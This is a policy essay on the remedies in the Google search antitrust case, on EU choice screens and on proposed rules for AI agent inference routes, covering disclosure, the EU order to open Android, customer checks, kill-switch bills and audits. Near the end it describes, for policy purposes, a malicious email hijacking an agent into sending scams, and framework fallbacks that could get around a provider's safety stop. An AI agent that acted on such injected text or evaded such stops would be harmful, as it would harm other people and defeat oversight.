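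There is good evidence that people do prefer Google. Apple executive Eddy Cue testified that Apple has to pick what is best for its customers, and that this is still Google, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). Cue was not a neutral witness, since Apple benefits from the payments, but in the search experiment almost all Google users also stayed with Google when the researchers asked them to choose.

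The Justice Department replies that even a company with the best product may not use contracts to keep rivals from competing. Google's conduct is also hard to explain by quality alone. If Apple would have chosen Google anyway, Google had little reason to insist on exclusivity when Apple asked for more flexibility.

People's preferences also depend partly on the default, because most Google users have little experience of anything else. Allcott and colleagues estimate that Bing's market share on American desktop computers would rise from 11% to 24% if everyone paid attention, could switch without effort and knew how good both search engines were. Google would still have about three quarters of the market, so its quality explains most of its lead. But the market would be noticeably more competitive if the second search engine had twice as many users.

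### What the remedies changed

Mehta decided on the remedies in September 2025 and made them binding on 5 December in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025). The governments had asked him to make Google sell Chrome and stop nearly all search-related payments to its partners. He refused both requests and instead removed the conditions that had made the payments exclusionary.

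| What the old contracts required | What the final judgment allows |
|---|---|
| Apple had to keep Google as Safari's only preset search engine to receive its share of revenue | Google can pay to be the default, but Apple can choose differently for each device or feature, such as Safari's private mode, and can promote rivals |
| Phone makers had to preinstall Google's search app and Chrome to get Google Play | Google can't make Google Play depend on either |
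| Samsung, Motorola and the carriers could not preinstall or promote rival search services | Google can't make payments depend on keeping rivals off a phone |
| Agreements ran for years | Agreements covering defaults or preinstallation must end within one year |

Google must also give qualified competitors some of its index and user data, and sell them search results under five-year licences. In the first year, a competitor can use Google's results for up to 40% of its American queries. The cap then falls, so that competitors have to build their own search technology. The September opinion set a six-year term for the whole judgment and provided for a technical committee to help enforce it.

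The one-year limit gives rivals a regular chance to compete for a default, as Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025) explains. This should help most when products are changing quickly, since a company with a much better product no longer has to wait years for a rival's contract to expire. It does less to offset differences in what companies can afford to pay. If Google can earn $100 from a phone's searches and a rival can earn $40 (invented figures), the rival will still lose the bidding each year.

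### Why the payments survived

Mehta acknowledged that the payments give Google's partners a strong reason to leave everything as it is, and that allowing the payments could weaken his other remedies. But he thought a complete ban might do more harm than good.

Under a ban on Google's payments, Apple or Mozilla could have kept Google without being paid, or moved to a search engine they thought was worse. If they had kept Google, it would have saved tens of billions of dollars in payments to Apple alone and kept most of its share of searches. Moving to a rival would probably have earned them less than before, because many users would have switched back to Google and the remaining bidders would not have had to match Google's offers.

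Mozilla's witness said that lower payments could eventually put its browser, Firefox, out of business. Samsung, Motorola and the carriers warned of weaker investment, more expensive phones or smaller subsidies. These companies were defending their own income, so their predictions deserve some scepticism. But the economists for both sides agreed that payments would probably fall at first. The governments' economist estimated that a ban could move up to 31% of queries to competitors, but Mehta considered that estimate too speculative.

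Mehta also cited as support Allcott and colleagues' estimate that making Bing the default everywhere would harm many users. He noted that AI companies had raised hundreds of billions of dollars, so some might be able to bid against Google in a way that older search companies could not. He said he would reconsider a ban if competition did not recover.

*Pay for Half*, from KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, proposes a compromise that would cap Google's payments for default placement so that at least half the market was open to rivals. Phone makers and browser companies would keep some of the revenue, which would reduce the risk to a company like Mozilla. The effect would depend heavily on how the court measured half the market. If it counted phones and not revenue, Google could keep paying for the half whose owners were worth most to advertisers.

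### How the judgment covers generative AI

No witness at the original trial described AI chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing described them as competitors. Mehta therefore extended the restrictions to chatbots so that Google could not repeat in AI what it had done in search.

The governments wanted to cover any product that used generative AI, while Google proposed several narrower categories. Mehta adopted the governments' definition but added Google's requirement that a product's main functions include answering questions on a wide variety of topics from publicly available information (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, 5 December 2025). Without that requirement, the definition would have covered the AI features in Gmail and Google Photos, which had nothing to do with the case.

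The definition covers the Gemini app, but it probably wouldn't cover an AI tool that only sorted email. Google can still pay Samsung to preinstall Gemini, but a new agreement can last no more than a year, and Google can't make the payment depend on Samsung also placing Google Search or Chrome.

### The appeals in December 2026

Google appealed in January 2026 and asked for a pause in the meantime (Bloomberg Law, *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search*, 2026). The Justice Department and the states also appealed on 3 February (Bloomberg Law, *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal*, 2026). Both sides have asked the appeals court to hear the case as early as 9 December (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). The court had not scheduled a hearing when the Justice Department filed its final brief on 21 October, and the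 appeals remained undecided in early December.

Google wants the court to overturn the finding that it broke the law. The Justice Department wants the payment ban, and argues mainly that Mehta had to decide first whether any remedy without a ban would restore competition in search. He could then consider the harm to Apple, Mozilla or phone buyers only to choose among remedies that would restore it. The states add that without a ban Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

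The American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against monopolies, argues in *Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* (2026) that the same thing is now happening in AI. It refers to the January agreement between Apple and Google, which is a weak example of buying a default because Apple reportedly pays Google under it. Google's payments to Samsung for Gemini fit the argument much better, though Gemini's growth could also owe a lot to its quality.

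Meanwhile, the two sides are arguing about how to carry out the existing judgment. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google has told Mehta the governments are demanding measures that go beyond it. In June, Mehta limited the data that Google can obtain from would-be rivals seeking help under the judgment, according to the case timeline in Law360's *UNITED STATES OF AMERICA et al v. GOOGLE LLC*. Companies that want Google's data must also show every year that they still plan to compete. Google asked for this rule to keep out companies that only wanted the data, but it also adds a step for small competitors that want to use the remedy.

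### Choice screens in the European Union

In July 2018, the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion over its Android contracts. An EU court later reduced the fine to about €4.1 billion. The Commission objected to some of the same terms that were at issue in the American case, including the requirement to preinstall Google's search app and Chrome in order to get Google Play. Google changed its contracts and later added choice screens.

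From March 2020, people setting up a new Android phone in Europe saw a menu of four search engines. Google had one place automatically, and its rivals bid for the other three in each country. They bid the amount they would pay for each user who picked them, so the auction favoured companies that earned more per user over more popular ones. Suppose that out of every 100 people who see the menu, five would pick search engine A and one would pick B. If A earns €4 per user and B earns €10, B can bid more, although A would attract five times as many people and earn twice as much in total.

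DuckDuckGo and other small search companies objected to having to pay, through an auction, for places on a choice screen meant to help them. In 2021, Google dropped the auction, made participation free and expanded the menu to as many as 12 search engines.

The Digital Markets Act, an EU law that sets rules in advance for the largest technology companies, led to more choice screens in March 2024. Google had to offer a choice of search engine in Chrome as well as on Android, and Apple had to offer a choice of browser on iPhones. Some small browser companies soon reported growth. Aloha, for example, said its number of EU users rose by 250% in March.

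Such figures can reflect very small changes in the market. A browser that goes from 0.1% of users to 0.35% has also grown by 250%, but has gained only a quarter of a percentage point. Companies also have more reason to publicise a good month than a bad one. And people who switch browsers don't necessarily switch search engines. Firefox, like Safari, normally uses Google by default, so someone who leaves Safari for Firefox may still send every search to Google.

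Economists Francesco Decarolis, Muxin Li and Filippo Paternollo studied the Android screens in the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbouring countries), Russia and Turkey. Hovenkamp reports that they found Google's share fell by anywhere from less than 2% to 12%, depending on the country and the screen. The falls in Europe were at the bottom of this range, and an expert in the American case, citing a recent study, put them at 0.5% to 1.5%. Decarolis and colleagues also found no evidence that the screens made phones more expensive. That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't address the phone makers' warnings about a payment ban, which would cost them far more.

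Timing may explain part of the small European effect. The 2020 screen appeared only when someone set up a phone, so it reached the public slowly. If a third of people set up a phone each year and 5% of them pick a rival, Google loses about 1.7 percentage points in the first year. But the effect would still be small after everyone had seen the screen, because most people who see it pick Google.

### Why Russia was different

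Yandex, a Russian search company, complained about Google's Android contracts in 2015, and Russia's competition authority ruled against Google that year. Under a settlement in April 2017, Google agreed to stop demanding exclusivity and to let phone makers preinstall rival search engines. It also agreed to show a choice screen in Chrome on phones people already owned.

According to Yandex, its share of searches on Android phones in Russia rose from under 40% before the settlement to roughly half by the end of 2018. Not all of the increase was due to the choice screen, because phone makers could now preinstall Yandex, which would have brought in users even without a menu. Yandex could also have been gaining for other reasons. Studies of market share can't easily separate the screen's effect from that of the new contracts, because both arrived within months of each other.

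The most important difference was probably that Yandex was already the most popular search engine in Russia. Many people who used Google on their phones knew Yandex well from their computers, so they could judge from experience whether they wanted it on their phones too. A German who saw DuckDuckGo on the European menu was much more likely never to have heard of it.

The pattern was somewhat similar in the American experiment, where Bing users, most of whom already knew Google, were much more willing to switch when asked than Google users were.

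### Testing policies on a model

Governments can't easily try several remedies on the same market, but Allcott and colleagues used their experiment to simulate some of them for American desktop users. The table gives their estimates for a market with only Google and Bing. The last column is the change in consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it.

| Policy | Google's share | Change in consumer surplus per user per year |
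|---|---|---|
| Current defaults | 88.9% | None |
| Choice screen in Chrome | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Active choice in both Chrome and Microsoft's Edge | 89.1% | +$5.47 |
| Bing as the default everywhere | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| Bing as the default for two weeks, then a choice screen | 74.1% | +$0.06 |
| Google shares its search data with Bing | 88.9% | +$0.01 |

(The data-sharing estimate also allows for search engines improving as they gain users. The researchers describe that part of their work as more speculative.)

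A choice screen in Chrome would add 1.3 percentage points to Bing's share, close to the change seen in Europe. Giving Edge users the same choice would help Google slightly, because Edge defaults to Bing and many of its users prefer Google. Users would also gain far more from it, about $42 a year for each person on Edge. A regulator who wants people to have the search engine they prefer might therefore support an Edge choice screen that a regulator who wants to reduce Google's share would reject.

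Making Bing the default everywhere would shift almost 39 percentage points of market share, but users would lose an average of $73 each per year. Chrome users would lose about $84 on average. Nearly all of that loss would fall on the third or so who never reconsider their search engine, at roughly $250 a year each. These estimates depend on how the model treats people with very strong preferences. Allowing for stronger preferences raised the average loss for all users from $73 to $110.

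A two-week trial of Bing followed by a choice screen would cut Google's share by about 15 percentage points and leave users almost exactly as well off as before. During the trial, people would learn what Bing is like. The screen would then give inattentive users a way back to Google that they would not have found by themselves.

The overall gain of six cents is the difference between a cost and a slightly larger benefit. The researchers assume that people get a new computer, and so repeat the trial, every six years. Two weeks with the wrong default then costs an average of about 47 cents a year, and better choices afterwards are worth about 53 cents a year. If people repeated the trial every two years, they would instead lose about 88 cents a year. That loss is still very small compared with $73, but it suggests that regulators should not restart the trial every time someone buys a phone.

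The model leaves out some things that could change the results. Google might respond by improving its product or redesigning its pages, which would probably reduce the effect on its share. People who liked Bing might recommend it to others, which would increase it. When the researchers assumed that people who stayed with Bing had formed a habit instead of learning that it was good, the market shares hardly changed and a delayed screen became slightly less valuable to users. (Three of the five researchers have since joined briefs in the Google appeal.)

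### When to ask people to choose

Mehta used these simulations to explain why he would order neither a payment ban nor choice screens. He concluded that a ban would hurt inattentive users and that a screen would change very little. Both conclusions follow from the simulations, but he considered the two remedies separately. In their ProMarket article, the researchers recommend combining them by first barring a monopolist from buying the defaults, so that people start with a rival, and then requiring a choice screen after people have had time to try it.

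The governments asked for both a payment ban and choice screens, but their proposed screen would have appeared when people first used a device, before they had tried anything new, and then once a year. The yearly screen could have helped people who had spent the year using a rival, but without a payment ban there would have been few of them, because Google would probably have kept buying most of the defaults. Leon Musolff, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that just removing Google's default wouldn't work, and that the useful step would be to get people to try an alternative.

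A trial also needs a rival worth trying. Bing had improved enough that a third of the people paid to switch to it kept it, and Yandex was already a leading product. Two weeks with a poor alternative will only confirm that people were right to stay with Google. In Hovenkamp's model, making a weaker competitor the default on every device usually harms users, but making it the default in a small part of the market can push the leader to improve for everyone. A regulator could therefore start with one browser or one group of new phones, and extend the trial only if enough people chose to keep the rival.

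An American court would probably not order any of this in a case like Google's. Mehta thought judges should not redesign products, and the case concerned Google's contracts with other companies, not its design of Chrome. A delayed screen would involve a judge in even more design decisions, including which rival came first and for how long. The EU's 2024 screens did not depend on an antitrust judge's powers, because lawmakers had required them in the Digital Markets Act.

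## Rules that could govern default routes for agents

The search remedies had to balance rivals' access to users against what users preferred. Rules for agents also have to allow for oversight. The companies on an inference route hold some of the few records that could expose a dangerous agent, and they can stop it by refusing its next request.

### Why oversight and protection conflict

If nearly all agents sent their requests to one provider, a regulator would have only one company to inspect, and that company could spot patterns across millions of accounts. It could also read a great deal of private correspondence, favour a sponsor, or cut everyone off. Spreading the traffic over many providers limits the harm any one of them can do and lets rivals compete, but then nobody can see all the traffic.

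Suppose a fraudster runs 20 accounts, and providers investigate whenever five or more accounts behave alike. A single provider with all the traffic would see all 20 and investigate. If the accounts were spread evenly over ten providers, each would see only two, and none would investigate.

Providers can reduce this problem by sharing a description of the suspicious pattern rather than anyone's emails. A US bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would exempt companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about AI security risks in good faith, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026).

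A provider can also screen requests equally well whether users chose it as their default or it paid for the position. Rules about how companies win defaults should therefore have little effect on oversight, while rules about records involve a much harder trade-off.

| Rule | Who it would bind | Likely effect on oversight | Likely effect on capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of the route and of payments for it | Framework makers, device makers and routers | Tells investigators which companies to ask | Exposes paid placement but doesn't prevent it |
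| Active choice at set-up | Framework and device makers | Almost none | Small reduction |
| A trial followed by a choice | Framework and device makers | Splits an agent's records between two providers | Larger reduction, if the rival is good |
| Portable memory and credentials | Assistant makers and model developers | Makes it easier for a banned user to continue elsewhere | Makes leaving a bad provider practical |
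| Limits on exclusive defaults | Companies that buy defaults | Almost none | Keeps some routes open to rivals |
| Access duties on operating systems | Google and Apple | Spreads activity over more companies | Weakens the device maker's control |
| Records, customer checks and incident reports | Routers and providers | Large improvement | Creates more data to steal or misuse |
| Independent audit | The largest routers and providers | Tests what companies report about themselves | Best chance of finding hidden favouritism |

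### Disclosing the route

Under a disclosure rule, the set-up program would name every company that might receive the agent's text, including those that handle fallbacks and side tasks. It would also say how long each company keeps the text and whether any of them had paid the framework or device maker. Such payments can now stay private until they come out in court, as Google's payments to Samsung for Gemini did.

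A router may pick a different provider for each request, so the notice could list only the possible recipients. The framework could log the actual recipient afterwards, if the router passed on the provider's name.

Most users probably wouldn't act on these disclosures. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a "Sponsored" label made no significant difference to what people chose, and a parent in a hurry will click past a list of companies. Disclosure would be more useful to researchers, who could check whether new users follow a change of default. Agent frameworks could also use it to apply a user's rules. A parent could decide once that no company may keep the family's text for more than 30 days, and the framework could then refuse any route that didn't comply.

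### Active choice and trials

An active-choice rule would stop installers from preselecting a provider. If OpenClaw found logins for both ChatGPT and Claude, it would show both in random order and wait for the user to choose. This would take the user a few seconds and prevent the framework's maker from quietly favouring one company.

If agent users behave like the people in the search experiment, asking them to choose a default would do little for an unfamiliar rival, which would gain more if they tried it before choosing.

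For agents, however, a trial would create a privacy problem that a search trial largely avoids. During a two-week trial, a second company would receive the parent's inbox and the agent's long-term memory file. The parent might also learn very little, because the homework reminders look much the same whichever model writes them.

A better trial would replay past tasks. The user would pick ten harmless emails, and the framework would give them to both models with sending and buying switched off, then show the user both sets of proposed actions without naming the models. At the API prices assumed earlier, a run costs about 14 cents, so ten would cost about $1.40 with the second provider. The user would share only those ten emails instead of a whole inbox.

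Ten tasks will usually miss rare mistakes. If a model makes a serious error in one run out of 100, there is about a 90% chance that ten replays will show none. Nobody has tested this kind of trial on agent users, so its effect on their choices is unknown.

### Taking memory and credentials elsewhere

A portability rule would require assistant makers to let people export their agent's memory, standing instructions and schedules in a documented format. OpenClaw users already have most of this, because the files are on their own computers. People whose assistant keeps its memory on the maker's servers would gain much more.

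Some developers already build for easy switching. In the interview *Sovereign AI*, Mozilla.ai chief executive John Dickerson recommends being able to switch cloud providers and keeping an open-weight model as a fallback, because providers can and do turn off access. Mozilla.ai benefits from this advice because it makes any-llm, a tool that lets developers switch providers by changing one line of configuration. Still, the advice fits the Cursor dispute and Anthropic's changing subscription rules.

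Exporting an agent's memory creates a new risk, because a file that describes a family's habits, contacts and worries is valuable to a thief. It may also include things a teacher wrote in confidence. A portability rule would need to require users to confirm each export, so that a malicious plugin couldn't request one unnoticed.

A rule on portable credentials could require developers to honour an API key in any lawful framework, which they mostly do already. If the rule also covered flat-rate subscriptions, agents that run all night could push up the price for people who only chat, so it would be reasonable to start with metered keys.

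### Limits on exclusive defaults

The American judgment against Google already sets a one-year limit on its agreements to make Gemini a default, but it binds only Google. A general rule could bar any large provider from paying a framework or phone maker to exclude the provider's rivals.

The rule would have to cover free computing and staff time as well as money. OpenAI donates to the OpenClaw foundation and supports the project's inference, and no public evidence shows that either depends on a default. A similar arrangement elsewhere could be conditional. The law could allow such support in general but ban it when a company provides it on condition of being the default. This ban would be easy to write but hard to enforce, because two companies can have an understanding without putting the condition in a contract.

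A complete ban on exclusive deals could also protect the leaders, because a newcomer with 2% of the market might need a prominent exclusive placement to be noticed. Applying the ban only to companies with more than perhaps 30% of the market would avoid this, but regulators would first have to collect the figures, since nobody publishes a count of all personal-agent traffic.

### Europe's order to open Android

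The European Commission has gone furthest in regulating access to the device itself. It opened proceedings on Android and AI services on 27 January 2026 and adopted a binding decision on 16 July. According to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Gemini has had almost exclusive use of several important Android features, and about 60% of European mobile users have Android devices.

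The decision covers 11 features in four groups:

- **Starting the assistant:** a rival can respond to the home button or to its own spoken wake word, even when the screen is off.
- **Understanding the situation:** with the user's consent, it can use what is on the screen, data that other apps have stored and agreed to share, and live input from the microphone or camera.
- **Acting:** it can send messages, change phone settings, or operate another app in a hidden window while the user does something else.
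- **Running:** it can work in the background, use the models Google preinstalls on the phone, or install models of its own on equal terms.

Google must provide this free of charge, including on phones from other manufacturers. It can't make access depend on the rival being the default assistant. Google has until 1 August 2027 to finish most of the work and until 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their wake words at the same time.

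People who replace their phone's assistant should therefore lose fewer of its abilities. Someone in Germany could install an assistant that runs on Claude and still have it read the screen and act in other apps. The decision doesn't require Google to offer Claude inside Gemini. Phone makers may also still choose default apps and sell default placement, so a new Samsung phone in 2028 could still open Gemini from the side button.

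The main argument for regulation, from the Brussels think tank Bruegel (2026), is that most people carry one phone, so a company that can't reach them there can't easily reach them at all, and that ordinary antitrust cases can take a decade to produce a remedy.

Google objects mainly on security and privacy grounds. *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports Google's warning that giving outside apps such deep access would bypass safety protections in the hardware. Google also argues that Android is already open (Euronews, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026), but that is hard to reconcile with the Commission's list of features that only Gemini could use. The security objection is stronger, because an assistant that can operate every app in a hidden window could do great damage if it were malicious or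 easily tricked.

The Commission partly accepted this. For five features, including screen automation and access to other apps' stored data, Google may require rivals to pass privacy and security checks. Google must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027, accept applications from 1 May, and ensure that each assessment takes no more than four weeks.

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, argues that these checks give too much power back to Google. The five features are among the most valuable to a competitor. Google approves any outside certifier, appoints the body that hears appeals, and can temporarily suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of serious and immediate harm. The analysis contrasts these powers with the Commission's earlier decision on Apple, which held that a gatekeeper's discretion should not determine who gets access. It also criticises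 vague criteria, such as being "adequately hardened" against the risks of agents, and the reduced number of compliance reports that Google must routinely supply in publishable form.

Some screening is sensible, but Google shouldn't choose who reviews its decisions about competitors. The checks could also favour assistants with a fixed model. How well an agent resists a malicious email depends partly on its model, so a certifier would find it much harder to approve a framework whose users can switch between hundreds of models.

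Google and its parent company challenged the decision in the EU's General Court on 28 September 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission opened specification proceeding to assist Google*. Oliver Bethell, Google's competition director, said the measures would "weaken vital security protections on Android", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*. An appeal doesn't automatically suspend an EU decision, so Google's deadlines stand unless the court intervenes.

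### Access to websites and apps

The services an agent needs can block it even if the phone is open. *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights* (Boulos, 2025) argues for a legal right to use one's own data and accounts through any software. Its examples are Amazon blocking ChatGPT and Salesforce changing Slack's terms to keep out an AI search company. Boulos considers antitrust law too narrow because companies across the industry refuse access, whether or not they are monopolies. Boulos heads policy at Imbue, which makes tools for AI agents and would benefit from such a right.

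The argument is strongest when the user already has the right to do something by hand. If a parent may read the school's messages on a website, it is hard to see why their agent shouldn't. But the website's operator may struggle to tell an authorised agent from a thief with a stolen password.

According to Steptoe, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would require large online platforms to let users delegate certain activities to an agent, and would require companies providing such agents to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency. Registration suits a company that runs agents for other people better than it suits a parent running OpenClaw at home. If platforms accepted only registered companies' agents, the bill could push people back towards a few large providers.

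### Records, customer checks and incident reports

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, make the fullest case for regulating AI through an intermediary. They write about compute providers, the companies that rent out the hardware on which developers train and run large models, and propose four roles for them:

1. Protect models and confidential data from theft.
2. Keep records of who uses how much computing power.
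3. Verify customers' identities and some facts about what they are running.
4. Restrict access when a customer breaks the rules.

Governments already give banks and airlines similar duties. Heim and colleagues recommend that compute providers keep most information themselves and pass it on only when the law requires it or they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Their case study was a 2023 American executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, but their general argument doesn't depend on it.

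Much of the scheme would work without reading anyone's data. A provider can probably tell from billing records and basic hardware measurements whether a customer is training or running a model, and how much computing power the customer uses. This advantage largely disappears with personal agents, because a fraudster's agent and an agent helping with homework may send equally long requests at the same times of day.

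Heim and colleagues also limit their proposal to companies running AI at very large scale, and leave out services that sell access to ready-made models, a group that includes most routers. They note that the same four roles could still help governments that wanted to regulate these services. Applying the roles to households would affect far more people and much more sensitive information.

Customer checks could therefore depend on risk. For AI deployment, Heim and colleagues suggest thresholds based on scale, access to the outside world and how far a system can act without supervision. A router might verify the identity of anyone spending over $2,000 a month, which would exempt the school agent, since it costs $214 a month. A customer could avoid the check by opening ten accounts that each spend $1,900, so routers would also need a way to detect linked accounts.

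The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC ("know your customer") Proposed Rule* would require American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and make foreign resellers do the same. Including resellers is a good idea for inference too, because one router often buys from another. But the rule concerns rented infrastructure, so it probably wouldn't cover a router that sells only answers from ready-made models. Critics think that checking every foreign customer would harm privacy and do little against cyberattacks. An identity check wouldn't have stopped the attacker who used a victim's stolen key for three weeks.

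#### A bill on people who resell access

The *BLADE Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from two Republicans and two Democrats, comes closer to regulating intermediaries. It concerns "fraudulent account network providers", meaning foreign sellers who knowingly give someone in a country such as China or Russia access to a closed American model despite the owner's location restrictions. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to identify offenders. The government would then put them on an export blacklist and freeze their U.S. property.

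The bill would put government penalties behind restrictions that developers wrote themselves. That would help OpenAI and Anthropic against sellers who ignore a ban and open new accounts. The bill doesn't set any standards for ordinary routers, such as how long they may keep text or whether they may alter it. The drafting also seems to leave a gap, because the sanctions apply only to sellers who are themselves "persons of concern". An independent reseller in Singapore could supply a Chinese company and perhaps escape them.

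None of the bills on developers and deployers that Steptoe summarises specifically addresses routers, though its list is selective. For now, OpenAI's private approval rule partly takes the place of regulation. Developers have a good safety reason to vet routers, and they know their models' abilities better than a regulator does, but they are also deciding which businesses may compete with them. Like the Android decision, a public rule could require published criteria and limit each assessment to four weeks. It could also allow appeals to someone independent.

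#### Reporting an incident and ordering a stop

Two bills in the House of Representatives would require developers to report dangerous incidents. Developers would have seven days to report under the AI Incident Reporting Act and fifteen under the AI Kill Switch Act. An agent working at the school agent's rate would make about 1,050 requests in a week, so these reports would help people learn from an incident but would come too late to stop it.

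The Kill Switch Act, introduced on 23 July according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* (2026), also deals with stopping AI systems. Companies would have to be able to suspend a single account, user or pattern of use, as well as shut down a whole system. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to act in proportion to the danger, and they could ask it to reconsider. Neither bill had moved past introduction when Steptoe updated its list on 3 August.

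Being able to stop one account is valuable because the alternative can affect everyone. Blockchain Commons, which campaigns for people to run their own models, says Anthropic disabled two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers to comply with a government national-security order. Little went wrong, because the models were only days old and Anthropic's others kept working, but the episode is good evidence that a government can use a developer to withdraw a model from everyone at once. Blockchain Commons concludes that people should own the model and the hardware. That protects them from such an order, but it also means nobody outside the home can stop their agent.

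Keeping records longer would create a similar danger by putting more of people's lives within reach of government orders. Heim and colleagues mention that in 2022, the American government used a surveillance law to order Microsoft to provide access to more than 42,000 accounts. Another House bill, the People-First Chatbot Act, would instead limit how long companies keep chat logs, generally to five years, and ban them from selling the logs or using them for targeted advertising. A sensible rule would set a minimum retention period for account records and a much shorter maximum for text.

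### Independent audit

An audit could check whether a company serves the model it advertises, whether it deletes text on time, and whether sponsors influence what its agents do, which users can't easily check themselves. The auditor could use the inboxes of invented families, so it wouldn't need to read real people's correspondence.

Suppose an auditor gives an agent 1,000 shopping tasks with its normal advertising arrangements and 1,000 with all of them removed. If the agent buys a sponsor's product 35% of the time in the first set and 30% in the second, the estimated effect is 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 9. Only the provider can remove its own arrangements, so the auditor would need access inside the company and would also need to make sure the provider didn't treat the test accounts differently.

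The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would require the largest AI developers to undergo an annual independent audit of their compliance, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill concerns catastrophic risks, so its audits wouldn't necessarily detect an agent that favoured a sponsor's printer ink, and auditing inference routes would require separate standards.

Auditors usually depend on the companies they audit for payment and access, which can make them reluctant to report bad news. Heim and colleagues raise a related concern about compute providers that belong to an AI developer or have close financial ties with one, because both companies then gain from false reports. They suggest extra outside scrutiny and protection for whistleblowers. A regulator could also assign the auditor and collect the fee, so that the company couldn't choose a lenient one.

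### A framework with a million users

These rules can be combined so that no single company has every record. For example, the installer for a hypothetical framework with a million users could ask people to choose a provider, list everyone who will receive their text, and offer a replay test after a month. The framework's maker couldn't take money to make a provider the default. Users would keep their agent's memory and could save a working login for a second provider.

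In this example, 450,000 people go directly to provider A and 250,000 to provider B. Another 200,000 use a sealed router that can't read their text. The router sends half of these people to A and half to C, which hosts open-weight models. It includes a random code with each request to stand for the customer, and only the router can match the code to a name. The remaining 100,000 people run a model at home.

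| Party | Agents it handles | Records it holds | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework maker | None | Totals from users who agree to share their settings | Nothing directly, though it can release a fix |
| Provider A | 450,000 directly and 100,000 through the router | Text for 30 days; names and usage for a year, but only codes for the router's customers | Any account or code it serves |
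| Provider B | 250,000 directly | Text for 30 days; names and usage for a year | Any account it serves |
| Router | 200,000 | Names, codes and usage for a year, but no text | Any of its own customers |
| Provider C | 100,000 through the router | Text for 30 days, with codes instead of names | Any code it serves |
| Home user | Their own | Whatever they choose to keep | Their own agent |
| Regulator | None | Totals and incident reports | A particular account, by an order that its owner can appeal |
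| Auditor | Only invented families | Test results | Nothing |

Suppose a malicious email tricks one parent's agent, which uses the router and A, into sending scam messages to other families. A's software flags the text, a reviewer confirms the problem, and A stops the agent by refusing further requests with that code. A then gives the code to the router, which finds the customer and explains what happened.

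Today's fallback settings could undo this. If A refused, the framework might treat the refusal as an ordinary fault and switch to another provider that knew nothing about the scam. The rules would therefore need a standard signal for a safety stop, and the framework would have to respond by pausing and asking the user instead of trying the next provider. This should work for an agent that has malfunctioned or been hijacked. A criminal could remove this safeguard from an open-source framework, so stopping deliberate misuse would still depend on providers sharing what they knew and on banks and messaging services refusing harmful actions.

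Fallbacks should still work when a provider withdraws a model from everyone. If A withdrew its model, 550,000 agents would lose it. The router could move its 100,000 agents to C. If 60% of A's direct customers had saved a second login, another 270,000 agents could continue, and 180,000 would stop. If A were everyone's only provider, all one million agents would stop.

The regulator could still count the agents. The router and the three providers would report a total of 1.1 million, but this would count the router's 200,000 customers twice. The regulator could subtract the duplicates without learning any names, which would leave the 900,000 agents that send requests to an outside company.

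Privacy would be incomplete. If the providers' software wrongly flagged 0.1% of those 900,000 agents each month, reviewers would read parts of 900 innocent households' correspondence every month. Provider A would also hold the text from more than half of all the agents, and if it quietly favoured a sponsor, only the audit would be likely to reveal it.

The cost of keeping records and paying for audits could push small companies out. If it came to $500,000 a year, a company with a million customers would pay 50 cents per customer, while a router with 5,000 customers would pay $100. Small routers could reasonably have lighter duties on records and audits. They should not be exempt from rules against stealing credentials or altering replies, because the routers that Liu and colleagues caught doing this came from a sample of mostly obscure sellers.
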